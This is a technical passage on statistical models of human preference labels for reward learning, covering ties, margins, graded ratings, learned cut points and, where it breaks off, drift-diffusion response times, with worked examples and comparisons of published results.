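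The behavioural evidence they cite includes preference reversals, in which people choose A over B but put a higher value on B. However, according to *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026), nearly all published reversals are compatible with stable preferences if preferences differ between people and noise can vary with those preferences.

Consistency tests also can't detect a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something else, because that rater will give the same answer each time a comparison is repeated.

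### One reward for everyone or one for each rater

In the population with 25% reversed raters, fitting one reward and a β per rater gives the minority a β of −1, so their votes for B count as evidence for A. If the developer rules out negative values, the minority get a β of zero and have no influence. A minority who agree with everyone else about accuracy but want the opposite tone also get a β of zero if the gaps and the numbers of questions are equal for both. The fit then discards their sound judgments about accuracy along with their preferences about tone.

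Giving each rater a separate reward protects the minority, but it also treats raters' mistakes as preferences. A rater who believes that Jacob Zuma is still South Africa's president will pick his name every time, so her personal reward will rank the outdated answer higher. An assistant trained on that reward would confirm her error. When data are scarce, a flexible personal reward would also fit random slips as preferences.

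Ghafouri and colleagues would leave out or downweight non-attitudes, repair faulty questions, and reserve methods that represent several groups for genuine preferences. To tell mistakes from values, a developer could show the rater the relevant fact and ask again. Someone who picked Zuma out of ignorance will probably switch to Ramaphosa, while someone who likes curt replies will keep choosing them. But this only works for questions that a fact can settle. One PRISM annotator gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and no fact would show which score was the mistake.

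## How do ties enter the likelihood?

In one of Anthropic's datasets, a user asks for help setting up an outdoor running routine. One reply asks what kind of running she is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program she is looking for. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) cites this pair because ten reward models scored the replies only 0.003 apart on average. Many raters would call the replies equally good if the form allowed ties.

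The Bradley-Terry model gives a tie zero probability, because its probabilities for A and B add up to 1. In the derivation from noisy impressions, a tie would require two continuous random numbers to be exactly equal. A single recorded tie would therefore make the likelihood zero for every reward function.

Developers usually work around ties. Llama 3's developers discarded pairs with similar responses when training with DPO, according to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Chatbot Arena has counted a tie as half a win for each side, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes. Many projects leave out the tie button and make the rater choose.

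### A threshold for noticing differences

Rao and Kupper proposed a model with ties in 1967, reasoning that a judge can't detect very small differences. Suppose the rater's impression of the difference between A and B is the gap d plus logistic noise, with β set to 1 for now. She picks A if her impression is above the tie threshold a, picks B if it is below −a, and otherwise calls a tie.

$$P(A)=\sigma(d-a),\qquad P(B)=\sigma(-d-a),\qquad P(\text{tie})=1-P(A)-P(B)$$

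In terms of the strengths s = exp(reward), the same model is

$$P(A)=\frac{s_A}{s_A+e^{a}s_B},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{(e^{2a}-1)\,s_A s_B}{(s_A+e^{a}s_B)(s_B+e^{a}s_A)}$$

With a = 0 this is Bradley-Terry. (Subtracting a constant from the gap is also how margins work, as the next section explains.)

If the true gap is d = 1 and a = 0.5, the rater picks A 62% of the time, picks B 18% and calls a tie 20%. If a developer drops the ties, the log-odds of the remaining choices are ln(0.62/0.18), or 1.23, which overstates the gap. If she counts each tie as half a win for A and half for B, A gets 72% and the log-odds are 0.94, slightly below the true value.

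| True gap | Share of ties | Fitted gap, ties dropped | Fitted gap, ties halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 24% | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 20% | 1.23 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 2% | 4.48 | 3.88 |

The treatment of ties therefore changes the fitted scale and, slightly, the ratios of gaps. The largest gap here is 4 times the middle one, but it appears 3.7 times as large when ties are dropped and 4.1 times as large when they are halved. Liu, Ge and Zhu prove that halving ties can shrink a gap by at most a fixed amount, which is 0.12 at this threshold. Dropping ties can enlarge a gap by as much as a, which is 0.5 here.

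They also analyse forced choices. If a rater who sees no difference flips a coin, the expected pick rates are the same as with halved ties, so the fitted gap is again 0.94. They propose correcting the loss for this shrinkage. But a forced rater may instead follow a faint impression. If she picks A whenever her impression is above zero, the pick rate is σ(d), and ordinary Bradley-Terry gives the right gap of 1 with no correction. We can't tell from forced choices alone which kind of rater made them.

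### Davidson's model

Under Bradley-Terry, the odds of A over B equal the ratio of their strengths. Rao and Kupper's model breaks this rule, since at a gap of 1 its raters pick A 3.4 times as often as B, while the ratio of strengths is 2.7. In 1970 Davidson looked for a model that would keep the rule and still allow ties. He made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities (the square root of their product), which gives

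$$P(A)=\frac{s_A}{s_A+s_B+2\nu\sqrt{s_A s_B}},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{2\nu\sqrt{s_A s_B}}{s_A+s_B+2\nu\sqrt{s_A s_B}}$$

The parameter ν sets how common ties are. Two equally good answers tie with probability ν/(1 + ν), and ν = 0 gives Bradley-Terry.

If Davidson's model is right, dropping ties wastes data but doesn't bias the estimated gap. So the harm from dropping ties depends on why raters call them. Both models fit the example's 62%, 18% and 20% perfectly, Rao-Kupper with a gap of 1 and Davidson with a gap of 1.23 and ν = 0.29.

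A pair with a clear winner would help to choose between the two models. If raters pick A 88 times as often as B, Rao-Kupper with a = 0.5 predicts about 1.8% ties, and Davidson with ν = 0.29 predicts 5.7%. A few hundred ratings of that one pair could show the difference, but preference datasets rarely contain that many. Neither model can fit a preference cycle. Fang and colleagues place both in a family of models where, with ties split equally, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C.

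### The threshold has the same unit as the reward

Ties do not reveal the absolute reward scale. Let t be the threshold in units of reward, and put β back into the formulas:

$$P(A)=\sigma\big(\beta(d-t)\big),\qquad P(B)=\sigma\big(-\beta(d+t)\big)$$

Under the Rao-Kupper model, a rater with β = 1, a reward gap of 1 and a tie threshold of 0.5 has the same probability of giving each answer as one with β = 0.5, a gap of 2 and a threshold of 1. The data can show that the threshold is half the gap, but not the size of either. In Davidson's model, ν has no unit, so it can't fix the scale either.

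Knowing the threshold from another source would help determine β. Suppose a scoring guide tells raters to call two answers equal when they are less than one point apart. If the fit gives a = 0.5, β is 0.5 per point and a fitted gap of 1 equals two points. This works only if raters follow the rule.

Ties also don't stop the reward scale from drifting upwards when a network fits every training label, because the tie threshold can grow along with the rewards. In work by Afsharrad and colleagues, the boundaries between grades grew in the same way.

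What ties do add is information about close pairs. The Rao-Kupper formula for a tie can be rewritten as

$$P(\text{tie})=(e^{2a}-1)\,P(A)\,P(B)$$

For a known threshold, one tie therefore moves the estimated gap exactly as much as one vote for A and one vote for B would together. This is useful because most datasets have only one answer per pair, so the developer never sees two raters disagree. With a threshold of a = 0.5, a tie is 13 times as likely at a gap of 0 as at a gap of 4, while a vote for A is only 2.6 times as likely at a gap of 4 as at 0.

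For a gap of 1 and a known threshold of 0.5, 100 comparisons with a tie button carry as much information about the gap as 123 comparisons whose ties the developer discards, or 136 in which raters settle ties by flipping a coin. A tie button can also show when most raters have no preference, which forced choices hide.

### Ties in direct preference optimisation

Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley-Terry formula in DPO with each of the two tie models. They tested both versions on Chinese-English and French-English translation with a 7-billion-parameter model, and on summarising Reddit posts with a smaller one. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically against a reference. The best and worst translations formed a "clear" pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a "tied" pair. For summaries, they first ran ordinary DPO, then labelled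 the pair with the smallest fitted gap for each prompt as a tie. About 15% of the summary pairs were ties.

They assumed that equally good answers tie half the time, which means a = ln 3 and ν = 1. They did not estimate how often raters call ties.

Giving ordinary DPO the tied pairs as if each had a winner lowered performance on all three tasks. The two tie models, given the same pairs, performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and they stayed closer to the starting model. The theory predicts this, because the best policy for a pair with a true gap of zero keeps the starting model's odds between the two answers.

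The fitted gaps on new Chinese-English pairs differed much more. The table shows the mean for training with λ = 0.1, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Training | Gap on clear pairs | Gap on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 (12.0) | 0.7 (13.2) |
| Ordinary DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 (3.3) | 0.4 (4.8) |
| Rao-Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 (4.3) | 0.0 (1.3) |
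| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 (5.8) | 0.0 (2.0) |

When the model was trained without ties, its reward gaps on tied pairs averaged close to zero only because large positive and negative gaps cancelled. The model gave very different rewards to translations of almost equal quality. Chen and colleagues then used the Rao-Kupper formula to sort new pairs into wins and ties. They identified 33% of the ties using the gaps from ordinary DPO on clear pairs, and 72% using the gaps from Rao-Kupper training.

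No human rater labelled these ties. The experiment used the best and worst of 32 translations as a clear preference and the two closest as a tie, which left out the intermediate cases where human raters would be least consistent. It shows that both models can use clean ties, but it doesn't test how they handle ties from human raters, some of whom choose a tie out of boredom. Liu, Ge and Zhu also found that a tie model beat Bradley-Terry, but language models labelled their ties, and they name the lack of human ties as their main limitation.

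### Reward models and chatbot rankings

Some newer systems account for ties when fitting rewards. *Reward Lightning* (2026) trains a reward model for generated video with a likelihood that includes ties, because plain Bradley-Terry often gave tied pairs sizeable differences in reward. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trains language models on tournaments between moral arguments. These tournaments produce ties, so it fits Rao-Kupper strengths and uses them as rewards. A prior keeps the score of an undefeated argument finite.

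*Reward Lightning* fixes its tie parameter at 5, which in the Rao-Kupper formula means that equally good videos tie two times in three. A fixed threshold can distort the scale more than dropping ties does. For the raters who choose A, B and a tie 62%, 18% and 20% of the time, a fit that assumed a value of 5 would give a gap of 1.82 instead of 1. Chen and colleagues' value would give 1.39. Estimating the threshold along with the rewards avoids this error if the dataset records enough ties.

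In chatbot rankings, the items are whole models, and a tie means something different. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, in which 30–40% of the votes were draws. They processed the votes in order and predicted each outcome before updating the ratings. Not updating the ratings after draws raised accuracy by a relative 0.5% to 3% for four rating systems, even though the systems still had to predict the draws. Skipping updates for the same number of randomly chosen votes made almost no difference.

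Draws were hardly more common between models with similar ratings. Among 3,000 questions labelled by GPT-4.1, they were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. This is evidence against reading a draw as a sign that the models are equally good. A strong model and a weak one can both name the capital of France, so their answers can be equally good even when one model is much better. The results are still consistent with a threshold for answers, where a draw occurs when two answers are close enough in quality.

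The threshold also depends on the rater. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) used GPT-4.1 as a judge, and only 4.25% of its verdicts on single-turn comparisons were ties. Its verdicts reversed the human voter's choice of winner 1,102 times, compared with 817 for a method that checks which facts each answer contains. A developer who pools human and AI labels should therefore give each kind of rater its own threshold and its own β.

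### Equal, cannot tell and not comparable

A rater may press the tie button because the answers are equally good, because she can't judge them, or because each is better in a different way. Only the first reason is evidence of a small gap in reward. A rater who doesn't know who South Africa's president is may call a tie between an answer with the right name and one with an outdated name, and both tie models would then pull the two answers' rewards together. A separate "cannot tell" button would let the developer leave that comparison out or ask another rater.

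The usual theory of preference has no separate category for the third case. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, 2024) gives the standard definition, that a person is indifferent between two options when she strictly prefers neither. If her preferences are consistent in the textbook sense, any improvement to one of those options must make her prefer it. This fits two equally good summaries, but not a choice between a frank medical answer and a gentle, vague one, because fixing a comma in the frank answer won't settle the choice. A threshold also breaks the rule, since the rater may not notice a change as small as a comma, so testing for the third case requires an improvement that she can see.

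Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, offer raters four answers: better, worse, equal and incomparable. They use "incomparable" for a conflict between objectives, and note that existing methods usually discard such pairs along with those the rater couldn't judge. In their model, each answer has a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. With two objectives, such as helpfulness and safety, let d₁ and d₂ be the gaps in favour of A. The scores are

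$$\text{better: }\tfrac{d_1+d_2}{2},\qquad \text{worse: }-\tfrac{d_1+d_2}{2},\qquad \text{equal: }u,\qquad \text{incomparable: }c\,|d_1-d_2|+v$$

Here u and v are the rater's general tendencies to answer "equal" and "incomparable", and c is her sensitivity to conflict. The table uses u = 1, v = 0 and c = 0.4.

| Gaps in helpfulness and safety | Better | Worse | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
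| 0 and 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 4 and 4 | 94% | under 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| 4 and −4 | 3% | 3% | 9% | 84% |

The first and last pairs both have a total gap of zero, so a model with one reward would have to treat them alike. With a single objective and no "incomparable" answers, the four-answer model reduces to Davidson's model.

Even with the extra answer, the data don't fully determine the objectives. Doubling the difference between d₁ and d₂ on every pair and halving c changes no prediction, so the size of the conflict has no natural unit. With two objectives, we can't tell from the data which is helpfulness and which is safety, and with three or more, infinitely many different sets of objectives fit equally well. Drago and colleagues also prove that no model with the behaviour they want can have a bowl-shaped loss, so training may stop at a poor fit. They illustrate the method in a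 small simulated grid, not with human raters. Asking raters to compare the answers separately on helpfulness and safety would show which objective is which, but it would add a question for every pair.

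## How do margins and strength ratings enter the loss?

On many labelling forms, raters mark which answer is better and by how much. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an Nvidia dataset whose annotators rated one answer "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, and could not mark a tie. Under the guidelines, an answer was "much better" if it was correct and the other wasn't, and "slightly better" if the difference was minor or a matter of taste.

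Three to five annotators judged each pair. Wang and colleagues kept the three closest ratings, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which those three ratings were more than two grades apart, then the 22% of the remaining pairs whose average rounded to zero. These steps raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, but they also removed much of the evidence about rater noise. If four annotators give 2, 2, 1 and −3, for example, the −3 is discarded. The remaining labels make annotators look more consistent than they were, so a fit that sets β to 1 will tend to make the reward gaps too large.

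### Margin, weight and soft label

Let g be the fitted gap in favour of the chosen answer, and let m be the strength rating as a number. There are three common ways to put the rating into the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\text{margin: } -\log\sigma(g-m)$$
$$\text{weight: } -m\,\log\sigma(g)$$
$$\text{soft label: } -p\,\log\sigma(g)-(1-p)\,\log\sigma(-g)$$

Meta introduced the margin with Llama 2 in 2023. One version used margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for grades from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as the company collected more data. Wang and colleagues proposed the weight, which has the same effect as repeating a "much better" pair three times. Apple's language-model team used soft labels, where p is an assumed probability that the stated preference is right, such as 0.95 for the top grade.

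Some papers also call the weight a margin, so it is safer to check the formula than to rely on the name. Wang and colleagues describe their method as using "the margin term outside of the log-sigmoid function", and a later paper labels it "DPO-margin-gt-scaled".

The two losses compare as follows for a pair that raters called "much better". The push is how strongly training raises the gap.

| Predicted gap | Margin loss | Weighted loss | Push from margin | Push from weight |
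|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.693 | 0.146 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 2.127 | 0.940 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| −3 | 6.002 | 9.146 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

In the middle row, where the gap is 1, the push is almost the same under both losses, and it always raises the gap. This counts against a concern raised by Wang and colleagues. They suggest that the high margin loss there, above 2 even though the model already puts the right answer first, could move the model away from correct predictions. The methods differ more at the ends. At a gap of 3 the margin still pushes hard, and at −3 the weight pushes almost three times as hard as the margin. Mistakenly rating the worse answer "much better" therefore does more damage under the weight, although Wang and colleagues note that raters make fewer such mistakes when the difference is large.

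Suppose each pair has one label, and training adds the earlier penalty of 0.05 times the squared gap. The gap then settles at these values:

| Loss | "Slightly better" | "Better" | "Much better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Margin of 1, 2 or 3 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Weight of 1, 2 or 3 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Soft label of 0.75, 0.85 or 0.95 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

Without a penalty, the margin and the weight both let the reward gap grow without limit. The soft label stops it at log(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.1, 1.7 and 2.9 for the three grades, but this means the developer sets the size of every gap by choosing p. If several raters judge each pair, their rate of agreement would be a better source for p than a guess.

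### A margin is a tie threshold without the ties

Suppose every pair has the same margin m, whichever answer wins. The margin loss then treats σ(d − m) as the probability of picking A and σ(−d − m) as the probability of picking B. These add up to less than the 1 that a choice model needs, and the missing part is

$$1-\sigma(d-m)-\sigma(-d-m)=\sigma(d+m)-\sigma(d-m)$$

This is the tie probability in the Rao-Kupper model with a threshold of m. At a gap of 1 and a margin of 0.5, the missing part is 20%, the same as the share of ties in the earlier example. The margin loss is therefore the likelihood of picks from raters who could have called ties but happened not to.

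Developers have to set the margin m by hand because raising it increases the loss on every pair, so fitting m to the data would make it as small as possible. Ties in the dataset prevent this, because a threshold of zero would give them zero probability.

A fixed margin also widens the gaps between rewards. If 73% of raters pick A, the fitted gap is 1 without a margin, 1.65 with a margin of 1 and 3.54 with a margin of 3. If 88% pick A, a margin of 1 raises the gap from 2 to 2.88. The order stays the same, but with a margin of 1 the gap at 88% is 1.75 times the gap at 73%, instead of twice. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, tested a margin of 1 on every pair in DPO, and the trained model ranked 71.2% of test pairs correctly with or without it. With a separate reward model, a developer who adds a margin should tune λ again, because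 the same λ lets the policy move further from the reference model.

A margin that depends on the rating has a more natural interpretation. Suppose a rater says "much better" whenever her impression of the difference is above 3. The probability of that answer is σ(g − 3), which is what the margin loss uses for the top grade. If she says "better" for impressions between 2 and 3, the margin loss uses σ(g − 2), the probability that she says "better" or "much better". It doesn't account for her not having said "much better", whereas an ordinal model does.

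### Learned cut points

Afsharrad and colleagues use the ordered logit, a standard statistical model for graded answers. The rater's impression is the reward gap plus logistic noise, as in the Rao-Kupper model. A row of cut points divides the possible impressions into grades, and she gives the grade whose interval contains her impression. For a grade k in favour of A, which runs from cut point ζₖ to the next one up,

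$$P(\text{grade } k)=\sigma(g-\zeta_k)-\sigma(g-\zeta_{k+1})$$

The top grade has no upper cut point, so its second term is zero. The loss is the negative log probability of the grade the rater gave, and training adjusts the cut points along with the rewards.

Suppose the cut points are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with −0.5, −1.5 and −3 for preferences in the other direction. If the gap is 1, her impression is above 3 with probability σ(−2), or 12%, and above 1.5 with probability σ(−0.5), or 38%. She says "A is better" when her impression is between 1.5 and 3, which happens 26% of the time. The probabilities of the other grades are calculated the same way.

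| Answer | Gap of 0 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is much better | 5% | 12% | 50% |
| A is better | 14% | 26% | 32% |
| A is slightly better | 20% | 24% | 11% |
| Equal | 24% | 20% | 5% |
| B is better, any grade | 38% | 18% | 3% |

With these cut points, a single "slightly better" label fits best at a gap of 1, halfway between 0.5 and 1.5, and a single "better" label fits best at 2.25. Only the "much better" label keeps fitting better as the gap grows without limit. With the penalty from the earlier table, the best gaps for the three grades are 0.8, 1.8 and 3.6. The gap for "slightly better" is therefore half what plain Bradley-Terry gives, while the gap for "much better" is the same as with a margin of 3.

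Grades are most useful for strong preferences. If the cut points are known, 100 graded answers carry as much information about the gap as 162 plain picks when the gap is 1, and as much as about 620 plain picks when it is 3. At a gap of 3, raters almost always pick A, so a plain pick reveals little. Grades reveal more because raters still divide between "much better" and "better".

Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the words mean the same in both directions, the cut points must be mirror images. They also test a version that learns the two sides separately, and a loss they call all-threshold. This loss treats one rating as six yes-or-no answers about whether the impression was above each cut point, and adds up the six logistic losses. A prediction that is wrong by several grades is therefore penalized at every cut point in between. The six answers aren't independent, so the sum isn't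 the likelihood of one rating. An indexing error in the printed formula gives "A is slightly better" the same target interval as "equal", so code that followed it literally would not distinguish between those two answers.

All these versions need a penalty to stop the cut points from growing along with the rewards. Afsharrad and colleagues tried penalty weights up to 10 and found that the best value lay between 0.1 and 5, depending on the model and dataset. The cut points settled early in training with a weight of 1 but moved in sudden jumps with a weight of 0.1. The researchers excluded models saved during those jumps because their rewards were unstable. The penalty weight sets the scale of the rewards and is still chosen by hand, although the researchers present learned cut points as a way to avoid the hand-chosen numbers of the margin and weight methods.

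### Do graded labels improve reward models?

Wang and colleagues compared three losses by training a 70-billion-parameter reward model with each one on the same pairs. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to score the better of two answers higher. The models trained with plain Bradley-Terry and with the margin loss both scored 91.5, and the model trained with the weighted loss scored 92.7. When training started from a model that already predicted helpfulness scores, the results were 92.7 for plain Bradley-Terry, 93.0 for the margin loss and 93.7 for the weighted loss.

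The lead of 1.2 points could come partly from tuning. For each loss, Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates, tested up to four saved models from each run on RewardBench and reported the highest score, so each figure is the best of about a dozen attempts. Plain Bradley-Terry did best at the highest learning rate they tried, so an even higher one might have helped it. Each score also has a sampling error of about half a point on a test of this size. The three losses performed almost identically in DPO, scoring 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions, with 95% intervals of nearly three points either way. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, then used the weight for a dataset of over 40,000 pairs, citing the earlier comparison.

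Afsharrad and colleagues tested more losses on smaller models. They used three base models, two training datasets and two benchmarks, which gives twelve settings. The table shows each method's average score across all twelve.

| Method | Average score | Settings in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit, mirrored cut points | 71.1% | 7 |
| Weight | 69.4% | 2 |
| Margin | 69.1% | 1 |
| All-threshold | 68.0% | 1 |
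| Ordered logit, separate cut points | 67.6% | 0 |
| Soft label | 66.8% | 1 |

The mirrored ordered logit leads by 1.7 points, but the researchers trained each model with only one random seed, and their results suggest that a lead of this size can arise by chance. The version with separate cut points can represent everything the mirrored version can and has only three more parameters, so with thousands of labels the two should perform about equally, but they differ by 3.5 points.

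Afsharrad and colleagues also tested corrupted labels, randomly moving the labels of some training pairs up or down by one grade. The RewardBench average was 84.3% with clean labels, 80.8% with three quarters of the labels moved and 84.6% with all of them moved. They interpret this as robustness. The results also suggest that scores vary by several points between runs, and that choosing the better answer on RewardBench depends little on the exact grade.

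Predicting the grade is a more direct test of what ratings add. On HelpSteer3 validation data, the mirrored ordered logit predicted the exact grade about 55% of the time and was within one grade about 85% of the time. On the HelpSteer2 test set, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and was within one grade 72.5% of the time. Always predicting "equal" would be exactly right for about 22% of HelpSteer2 pairs and within one grade for about 55%.

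Afsharrad and colleagues argue that the cut points must be learned together with the rewards. They froze models trained with the margin, the weight or soft labels, then fitted cut points, and at most 48.7% of the test predictions were within one grade. That is worse than always answering "equal", which suggests a problem with the fitting. They fitted the cut points to the training pairs, where the margin model reached 77.8%. A network's gaps are usually larger on pairs it has trained on, so those cut points were probably too far apart for new pairs. Fitting them on held-out pairs would give a fairer comparison.

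### Margins without a rating scale

Chittepu and colleagues replace the rating with another comparison. A rater sees two preferences, say A over B and C over D, and says which is stronger. The pairs can come from different prompts. In the loss for the stronger pair, the current fitted gap of the weaker pair serves as the margin:

$$-\log\sigma\big(g_{\text{strong}}-g_{\text{weak}}\big)$$

Training treats the weaker gap as a fixed number, because otherwise it could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. It also caps the margin and calculates it from a slowly updated copy of the model, because the margin fluctuated too much without these steps.

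In principle, such comparisons can measure ratios of gaps without relying on the logistic curve. If raters find A's lead over B exactly as large as B's lead over C, then A's lead over C is twice its lead over B. The comparisons don't give the gaps a unit, however.

The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, with six random seeds per method, and UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models scored the answers. Chittepu and colleagues used the differences between scores to decide which of two answer pairs showed the stronger preference. In one version of their method, every pair served as the stronger one equally often. In the other, they drew two pairs at random, so pairs with strong preferences were more often the stronger of the two and had more influence. The last column shows how often a larger reward model rated the trained model's answers higher than those of plain DPO.

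| Method | Test accuracy | RewardBench | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 75.5% | – |
| Margin of 1 on every pair | 71.2% | 75.8% | 54.9% |
| Margin from scores | 71.9% | 77.5% | 61.3% |
| Weight from scores | 72.1% | 77.1% | 53.7% |
| Compared preferences, equal use | 80.0% | 76.7% | 57.8% |
| Compared preferences, random pairs | 71.1% | 78.9% | 62.4% |

Here the weight gives a lower win rate than the margin, but Wang and colleagues found the weight better on RewardBench. Afsharrad and colleagues found almost no difference on average. Neither method looks reliably better.

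The table also shows that higher accuracy does not guarantee a better model. Using every pair equally raised test accuracy by almost nine points, mainly on weak preferences, but it did worse on strong ones and had a lower win rate than random pairing. Chittepu and colleagues think the model overfitted to noisy weak preferences.

Some of the gain in win rate may not come from using preference strength. A constant margin carries no information about which preferences are strong, yet training with one gives a win rate of 54.9%. In DPO, a constant margin can make the policy move further from its starting point, and a smaller λ might have had a similar effect. The fairest baseline would therefore be plain DPO with λ tuned for win rate.

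In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1-mini made about 10,000 comparisons between the preferences in 5,000 pairs. Random pairing won 62.2% of the time against plain DPO, compared with 56.9% for margins from scores. The intervals around these figures, of 1.8 and 1.5 points, do not overlap, so the lead is probably larger than seed-to-seed variation. RewardBench scores ranged only from 73.1% to 73.8% across all methods. The new method also used the extra comparisons, which plain DPO didn't get, and none of them came from humans. It is still unclear how consistently people can compare two preferences about unrelated prompts.

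Other methods take the margin from the model itself. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains reward models for chatbots that play fictional characters. Its reward model can also generate text, and the margin is the log-probability the model assigns to the chosen reply minus the log-probability it assigns to the rejected one. This is meant to require a larger reward gap when the model is confident that the label is right.

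Swapping the chosen and rejected replies changes the sign of this margin, so the two probabilities do add up to 1. But the best-fitting reward gap is the raters' log-odds plus the margin. Suppose 73% of raters prefer A, which is log-odds of about 1, and the model gives A's text a log-probability 2 lower than B's. With many labels for this pair, the best-fitting gap is 1 − 2 = −1, and the reward model ranks B first. Fang and colleagues try to avoid bad margins by also training the model to write good replies. They report a 13% improvement over Bradley-Terry, but this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the margin, because their full system also includes the extra training and a pool of 20,000 unlabelled pairs that the model helps to label.

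### What ratings can identify

Cut points, like the tie threshold, have the same unit as the reward. Ratings therefore determine reward gaps and cut points only in units of the rater's noise, and the absolute size of a gap remains unknown, as it does with ties.

But ratings can help separate the reward gap from β, which picks alone can't do, if the cut points stay the same in units of reward. Suppose the reward gap in favor of A is 1 and a rater's β is 1 on one question, while the gap is 2 and her β is 0.5 on another. If the form forces a plain choice and she follows her impression, she picks A 73% of the time on both. With cut points at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, the distribution of her ratings differs between the two questions.

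| Answer | Gap of 1, β = 1 | Gap of 2, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A is much better | 12% | 38% |
| A is better | 26% | 18% |
| A is slightly better | 24% | 12% |
| Equal | 20% | 10% |
| B is slightly better | 11% | 7% |
| B is better | 6% | 7% |
| B is much better | 2% | 8% |

Noise spreads out the rater's impressions, so she uses strong words more often in both directions on the second question. Because the cut points are the same for both questions, we can compare β between them without knowing how far apart the cut points are.

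The comparison fails if raters use different cut points. A rater with a gap of 1, β = 1 and cut points at 0.25, 0.75 and 1.5 would give the same ratings as those in the last column. She is no noisier than the rater in the first column, but she says "much better" more readily. From the ratings on one question, we can't tell whether a rater uses strong words loosely or judges a large gap carelessly. Afsharrad and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that all raters have the same cut points and a β of 1.

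Some evidence suggests that the words track the size of a difference. The HelpSteer2 annotators scored each response for helpfulness, and the difference between the two scores correlated with the preference rating at 0.90. About the strong preferences in particular, 93% came with a score difference of three or four points on the five-point scale. But the annotators gave the helpfulness scores just before rating the preference, so they may have only translated the score difference into words.

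### Raters who use the words differently

In HelpSteer3, the ratings for general, scientific and coding questions cluster around "better" for one answer or the other, while those for questions in other languages cluster around the middle of the scale. Wang, Zeng and their co-authors point out that different companies supplied the annotators for the two groups, and one may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments. The multilingual prompts were also older and possibly easier, which could have made the answers more alike. Over 6,400 people took part, so differences between individuals probably add to those between companies.

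Fitting one set of cut points to every rater lets differences in how they use the rating scale distort the fitted rewards. At a reward gap of 1, a rater whose cut points are half the usual size says "much better" 38% of the time instead of 12%. If she judges mostly poems, the fitted gaps between poems will be too large compared with those between tax answers. Weighting the loss by the rating also gives the poems she judges extra influence.

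One remedy is to multiply the shared cut points by a separate stretch factor for each rater. If raters share a reward function and judge enough of the same pairs, their pick rates determine the ratios of their β's, and their ratings then determine the stretch factors. If their rewards differ, the stretch factor also reflects some of the difference in how much they care.

When a rater has given few answers, the estimate of her stretch factor should be shrunk toward the group average, as with β. Suppose the logarithm of the stretch factor averages zero across raters, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and one rater's cut points look half the usual size. If the standard error of her log factor is 0.4, shrinkage moves the estimate from 0.5 to 0.78 times the usual size. If she gives many more ratings and the standard error falls to 0.1, shrinkage moves it only to 0.54.

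A developer can do this only if the data include each rater's identity and original ratings. Averaging three people's grades, as the HelpSteer projects did before training, mixes their cut points and treats the grades as evenly spaced.

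## Can response times separate strong preference from careful answering?

A rater who picks the better answer 88% of the time may have a clear preference and decide quickly, or a mild preference and think for a long time. Choices alone can't separate these cases, because they determine only the product of β and the reward gap. Labelling software can also record how long each choice took, and psychology has a standard model that links choices to times.

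### Evidence that builds up to a barrier

Roger Ratcliff introduced the drift-diffusion model in 1978. It describes a rater who gathers evidence until she has enough to decide. After τ seconds, her evidence in favour of A is

$$E(\tau)=m\,\tau+B(\tau)$$

The drift m equals the reward gap, and B(τ) is random noise with a mean of zero and a variance of τ. The rater picks option A when the evidence reaches a barrier at a, and option B when it reaches −a. A cautious rater has a high barrier.

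The chance p that she picks A follows from a property of this kind of noise, which is that the average of exp(−2mE) stays at its starting value of 1. When she stops, E is either a or −a, so

$$p\,e^{-2am}+(1-p)\,e^{2am}=1,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p=\sigma(2am)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with β = 2a, so a more cautious rater has a higher β.

The mean decision time takes one more step. The noise averages zero, so her average evidence when she stops is m times the mean time. It is also ap − a(1 − p), which equals a tanh(am). Therefore

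$$\text{mean time}=\frac{a}{m}\tanh(am)$$

| | Quick rater | Careful rater |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gap m | 1 | 0.5 |
| Barrier a | 1 | 2 |
| β | 2 | 4 |
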